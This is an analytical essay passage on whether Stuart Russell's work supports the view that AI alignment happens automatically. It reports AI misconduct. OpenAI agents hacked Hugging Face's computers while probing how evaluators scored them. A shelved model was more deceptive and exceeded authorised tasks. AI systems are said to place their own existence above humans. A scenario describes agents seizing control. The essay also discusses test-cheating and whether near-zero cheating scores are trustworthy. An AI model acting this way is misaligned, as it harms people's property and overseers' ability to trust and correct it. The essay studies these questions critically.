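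Russell doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the declaration or either bill. ABC News did not name him among the supporters, and the letter to Burnham came only from parliamentarians. His record suggests he would have mixed feelings. He insists that he wants a safety requirement, which conflicts with a permanent prohibition that would outlaw even a machine with the proof of safety he has been asking for. But the precursor rules resemble the ban on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents that he and his co-authors proposed in *Science* in 2024, which would also apply well before anyone had built a superintelligence.

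## Whether Russell's position allows that alignment is automatic

A prohibition would be unnecessary if superintelligent machines were going to be aligned anyway. Some people expect this, because they think AI will come to serve people as it grows more capable, with little effort beyond what companies already make to sell it. Russell has argued against this view for more than ten years, so it is mostly wrong to cite him in support of it. But he accepts parts of the optimists' case, and some of what he published between 2015 and 2017 could be mistaken for an endorsement of it.

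People who call alignment automatic may be making any of four claims:

- A sufficiently clever machine will understand human values and will therefore serve them.
- Customers and markets will force developers to solve alignment.
- Training on human writing gives a system human values.
- A machine built as an assistance game is aligned by construction.

### Russell's early grounds for optimism

Russell drafted the open letter of January 2015 and was the first to sign it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). That year he also wrote a short essay for Edge, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers. He gave five reasons to think that researchers could solve what he then called value alignment:

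1. There is plenty of evidence about what people do and, more importantly, about how other people react to it.
2. Machines can pass on what they learn, to the extent that people share the same values.
3. Companies have solid economic reasons to solve the problem as machines move into homes and onto roads.
4. Learning what people value does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
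5. Designers can give a machine very broad initial beliefs about human values and make it averse to risk. It should then talk to people at length, and study their literature and history, before it does anything serious.

He compared the evidence in the first reason to customary international law, which lawyers derive from what states usually do when they believe they are under an obligation.

A year later he was a little more definite, writing in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that he believed machines could learn enough about human values not to threaten the species. He expected designing algorithms that understand books and films about people to be much easier than designing a superintelligence. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk, Russell (2017) said that machines can learn a great deal from reading because most writing is about people doing things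 and other people getting upset about it.

Much of this has come true with language models. They learned from the written record, and they can explain why a family would be upset if the robot cooked the cat. As Russell predicted, they gained this ability well before anyone had built a superintelligence.

His optimism was always conditional, however. He told Edge's readers that he didn't think the problem was easy in practice, and in Scientific American he called a sufficient solution "feasible but not easy", provided that designers followed his three principles. Four of the five reasons concern what a machine can find out or what companies have a motive to do. Only the fifth concerns what the machine does with its knowledge, and it depends on designers choosing to build the machine that way.

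### Understanding people is different from serving them

Russell rejected the first claim in his 2019 article answering the sceptics, using Hume's separation of reasoning from aims. He had made the same point earlier for Edge, writing that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." The 2019 article added that reinforcement learning works this way in practice, since its algorithms are completely general and accept any reward signal.

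A machine can use an excellent understanding of people against them. Imagine a program that sells extended warranties to 100 customers. The warranty would save 20 of them £10 each and cost the other 80 £30 each. If the program earns a commission on every sale, learning more about the customers makes it better at persuading them:

| Program | Sales | Total effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Earns commission, knows nothing about the customers | 30, at random | −£660 |
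| Earns commission, knows them well | 90, including all 20 who benefit | −£1,900 |
| Works for the customers, knows them well | 20 | +£200 |

The last two programs have the same knowledge and differ only in what they are trying to achieve.

Optimists have a better argument than the one Russell rejected. Hume's point is that any level of intelligence *can* go with any aim, which leaves open how often a given kind of training produces a given combination. A modern language model has already learned a rich concept of what a user wants. Its developers may only need to direct the model towards that concept, which could be far easier than writing a complete list of human concerns. If so, Russell's premise that people can't state their objectives matters less than it used to. But somebody still has to direct the model and check whether it worked, and a model that understands its developers well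 is also better able to tell them what they hope to hear.

### How far the market helps

Russell's story about the cat originally included an economic argument. In Scientific American he argued that one such dinner would put the whole domestic robot industry out of business, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to get human values right. He repeated the argument in his 2016 lecture slides, where he noted that even machines less intelligent than people need value alignment if they work around people, and added "strong economic incentives!"

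The incentive is strong in this case because the customer is the one harmed. She notices at once and tells the newspapers, and other customers stop buying. The manufacturer can also correct the fault in the next model. None of this helps much when the harm is slow, falls on someone other than the customer, or leaves no survivors.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model six months early, with a 1 per cent chance that the model kills everyone. The shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion and the early release looks profitable. The expected number of deaths is 80 million. The shareholders would also die if the model killed everyone, but the company's accounts don't include that loss.

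Nuclear power is a good example of how markets and voters respond to danger, because the public punished the industry severely, but only after accidents. Russell used this example in his 2019 article to make a different point. Pinker had argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would eliminate any serious risks from AI. Russell replied that this culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what he was doing. He also described the decline of nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Italy abandoned it, several other countries announced plans to do so, and from 1991 to 2010 the industry's net new capacity each year was about a tenth of what it had been just before Chernobyl.

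Competition weakens the incentive further. PC Gamer reported that Russell said in his testimony before the Musk trial that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told him the companies were in a race they couldn't pull out of. Executives in that position may want their systems to be safe and still release them too early.

OpenAI's recent history supports both sides. In August 2026 the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The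 Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Russell told The Information that the decision to shelve the model was "about time".

OpenAI gave up revenue, at least for a while, because its product was badly aligned, so commercial incentives and safety rules can work. But it had not expected the model to be deceptive, and it found out only by testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported. Alignment that depends on a company searching for faults and giving up a launch is hardly automatic, and it would fail if a model concealed its faults well enough.

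Companies also have an incentive to *appear* safe, since customers can't punish a fault they don't know about. In July 2026, during a test that went wrong, OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz reported in *AI 185 preference cascade* that OpenAI had decided not to disclose an earlier episode, the "Wiki Incident".

### Whether human writing brings human values

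The third claim is the only one that language models made popular. It seems reasonable to expect a system that learns from billions of pages of human writing to absorb human values along with grammar. Russell accepts much of this premise, and told the Senate that imitation would give machines human-like objectives. But he does not think this would be good, because people want many things for themselves that a machine should not want for itself.

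Russell had seen this difficulty before language models existed, and wrote in the Edge essay that a robot should learn the value of coffee to its owner without coming to want coffee itself. The 2019 passage that he later pointed out to Noema makes the point more broadly. He wants designers to avoid the mistake of "putting in values", because getting them exactly right is so difficult. A machine that had simply acquired human values would have its own opinions about how people should live, and might act on them.

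It would also matter whose values the machine acquired. Russell's slides describe people as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent" and weak-willed, and he wrote in Scientific American that some people are plain evil and that machines should neither help nor emulate them. The written record includes both *Mein Kampf* and the Sermon on the Mount. It also includes many objections to *Mein Kampf*, which is why Russell thinks a machine can learn so much from people's reactions. But a system trained only to predict text has to predict what villains say as well as what heroes say.

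Russell thinks the evidence already suggests that alignment is not automatic. In the same pre-trial testimony, he said that AI systems "consider their own existence to be more important than that of human beings". He was too confident, given how much the results of such experiments depended on the prompts. Still, if human writing made AI systems safe, we should expect almost no such behaviour, even under temptation, just as we expect a decent person not to blackmail a colleague when it would be convenient.

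### Why a conditional guarantee is not a prediction

The fourth claim is closest to Russell's view, because a machine that really plays an assistance game is by definition trying to serve the person.

Even so, "aligned by construction" is close to the opposite of "aligned automatically", because someone has to design the alignment in, as an engineer fits a safety valve to a boiler. Russell's slides call his proposal "Provably* beneficial*", and the difficulties lie in the qualifications that the asterisks mark.

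One of the guarantees that he mentions there is "probably approximately aligned learning". The name is a play on *probably approximately correct* learning, a standard theory of how much a machine can learn from examples. In the simplest case, the machine has to choose among N possible rules, one of which is right. It has at least a 1 − δ chance of finding a rule that errs in no more than a fraction ε of cases if the number of examples is at least

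(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If there are 1,000 possible patterns of preference, about 990 examples are enough to give a machine a 95 per cent chance of learning people's preferences with an error of at most 1 per cent. That is encouragingly few, but the result assumes that the machine's future cases will resemble its examples. A superintelligence would soon face choices unlike any it had seen people make, so the theorem would no longer apply.

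All of Russell's guarantees that a machine will behave well depend on certain conditions. The off-switch theorem, for example, assumes among other things that the machine still has something to learn from the person, which may stop being true once it has updated on all the evidence. Predicting that a machine will behave well therefore also requires knowing how likely the conditions are to hold.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the first superintelligence will be an assistance game that meets every condition, and that such a machine would be safe 99 per cent of the time. The chance of safety by this route is 0.05 × 0.99, or just under 5 per cent. The theorem does not apply to the other 95 per cent of cases, so the overall chance of safety could be anything from about 5 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Both an optimist and a pessimist about superintelligence could therefore accept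 Russell's mathematics.

The 5 per cent is invented, but a low figure seems reasonable because no leading company builds its main models this way. The guarantee is a useful reason to adopt the design, but not a reason to feel reassured about companies that haven't.

### Russell's warning in June 2026

Russell's recent statements are even harder to reconcile with automatic alignment than his early ones. In June 2026 he told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that humanity was losing control of AI. The notice *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) also reports this warning. According to osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*, the fullest English account, Russell said that even developers in Silicon Valley don't know what goals their systems have or how the systems mean to achieve them. He thought people would try to switch the machines off once they noticed they were losing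 control, and the machines would have every incentive to resist.

He also gave specific examples of how a machine might gain power. Hitler, he said, could speak through only one microphone at a time, whereas an AI system could hold separate conversations with billions of people. It could also act in the physical world through robots, partly autonomous weapons or biological laboratories. The interview adds little evidence about how likely any of this is.

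Russell said that establishing the necessary safeguards could take up to ten years, and he wanted a pause in development for that reason. In 2016, when he wrote that there were "probably decades" in which to plan for superintelligence, he thought researchers had more time than they needed. He now thinks they have less than they need. This explains much of the change in his tone, because he still proposes the same remedy as he did ten years ago, a machine whose only objective is to further human interests.

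Russell also thinks a loss of control is highly probable if companies keep developing superintelligence without aligning it, understanding it or guaranteeing its safety.

### How well aligned are today's models?

The best evidence for the automatic view is that the most capable models usually behave well. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in November 2025 that most current language models were pretty well aligned. But he titled the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* because he thought the difficult part had not yet arrived. People can still check most of what today's models do, and he expected trouble once they no longer could, or once developers trained models on long tasks in which gaining power is useful. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction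 within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

These two judgements are compatible. A learner driver who has had no accidents in a car park may be doing well, but we don't yet know how he will drive on a motorway.

The good behaviour also took a great deal of work. A network that has only learned to predict text will continue a racist rant just as it would continue a recipe. Companies then spend months training it to be helpful and honest, testing it and training it again. The result is evidence that such work succeeds, at least at present levels of ability, but not that alignment needs no effort.

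That work can also produce better test scores without better behaviour. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published results from a test that tempted models to cheat on hard problems, under conditions much like those that had led to the attack. Transformer reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, cheated 0.0 per cent of the time. OpenAI called it the world's most aligned model. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who had investigated the attack, was not encouraged that several specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to almost zero.

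The score shows only that OpenAI had fixed the fault it knew about. If a model has twenty ways of cheating and its developer has found and trained away five, the model will get a perfect score on a test of those five even if the other fifteen remain. Transformer accepted, however, that OpenAI's wider evaluations suggested a real improvement over earlier models.

The attack is stronger evidence against the automatic view than any test score. Spektrum's *Über 1000 Experten fordern KI-Bremsmechanismus* describes it as a hacking attack that AI carried out independently. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. Nobody had asked for this, and the agents had apparently not acted out of hatred or a wish to survive. They behaved much as Russell would expect of systems that pursue a score. One incident doesn't show how common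 such behaviour is, but it refutes the idea that capable models trained on human writing will reliably respect other people's property.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is one of the more careful optimistic replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In its scenario, developers tell a group of AI agents to prevent a takeover and give them whatever powers they need. The agents could then seize control themselves, for example by replacing people with puppets that constantly praise the agents. People could trust the agents only if they kept following instructions after moving from training, where they had few powers, to a world where they could do anything. The essay calls it "at least plausible" that agents trained with today's ordinary methods will do so by default.

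The argument relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have children, but people invented contraception, and the book treats this as an example of training goals failing to carry over to new circumstances. The essay replies that people still want children. Both observations are correct. The original aim has survived in a recognisable form, but in many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves. If an AI system's concern for people survived to about that extent, it might or might not be enough to keep us safe.

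"At least plausible" is also much weaker than "automatic". The essay relies on developers applying alignment training, and a plausible hope is far from meeting Russell's standard of a risk no higher than one in 100 million. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that alignment was not keeping pace with capabilities and that monitoring what models do was rapidly becoming harder.

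Franzen doubts the extinction scenario for another reason. He is more worried that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. An obedient machine would make this easier, so if alignment means serving the people a system affects, it requires more than following instructions. A model that perfectly carried out a dictator's orders would be aligned with him but with few of the other people it affects.

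### Is Russell too hopeful?

People who think alignment is nearly impossible have the opposite complaint about Russell. He wrote in 2019 that the risks of AI were "neither minimal nor insuperable", and he still speaks as if researchers could produce a safe design given time. His slides come from a 2016 meeting that MIRI helped to organise, when its researchers were also looking for mathematical solutions, but they have since become much more pessimistic. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI predicts that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

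This pessimism is partly about trial and error. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that engineers normally learn by failing, often for decades, but that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. The method therefore has to work the first time it matters. Russell would agree, which is why he wants proofs. Yudkowsky objects that a proof about an idealised machine offers little protection if the real one differs from it in a way nobody noticed.

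Russell conceded something close to this in his Edge essay, where he wrote that researchers did not yet understand how much the danger from small errors in alignment might grow as decision-making ability increases. This is in tension with his later reply to Yudkowsky about a slightly wrong prior, in which he assumes that small errors have small consequences.

His estimate of up to ten years also looks optimistic compared with his group's progress. The group took nine years to get from the first assistance game to an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with the right answers available during training. Nobody knows how many more steps it would take to build a machine that could safely advise a government. But very few people worked on the problem during those nine years, and they did not have AI systems that could prove theorems for them. A large, well-funded effort might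 go much faster.

MIRI's criticism implies that Russell underestimates the work alignment requires, so it does not make his position any more compatible with automatic alignment. In practice, the criticism affects how long a pause should last. If governments stopped development for ten years and researchers still had no safe design at the end, MIRI would want the halt to continue, and so should Russell, by the terms of the Statement he signed.
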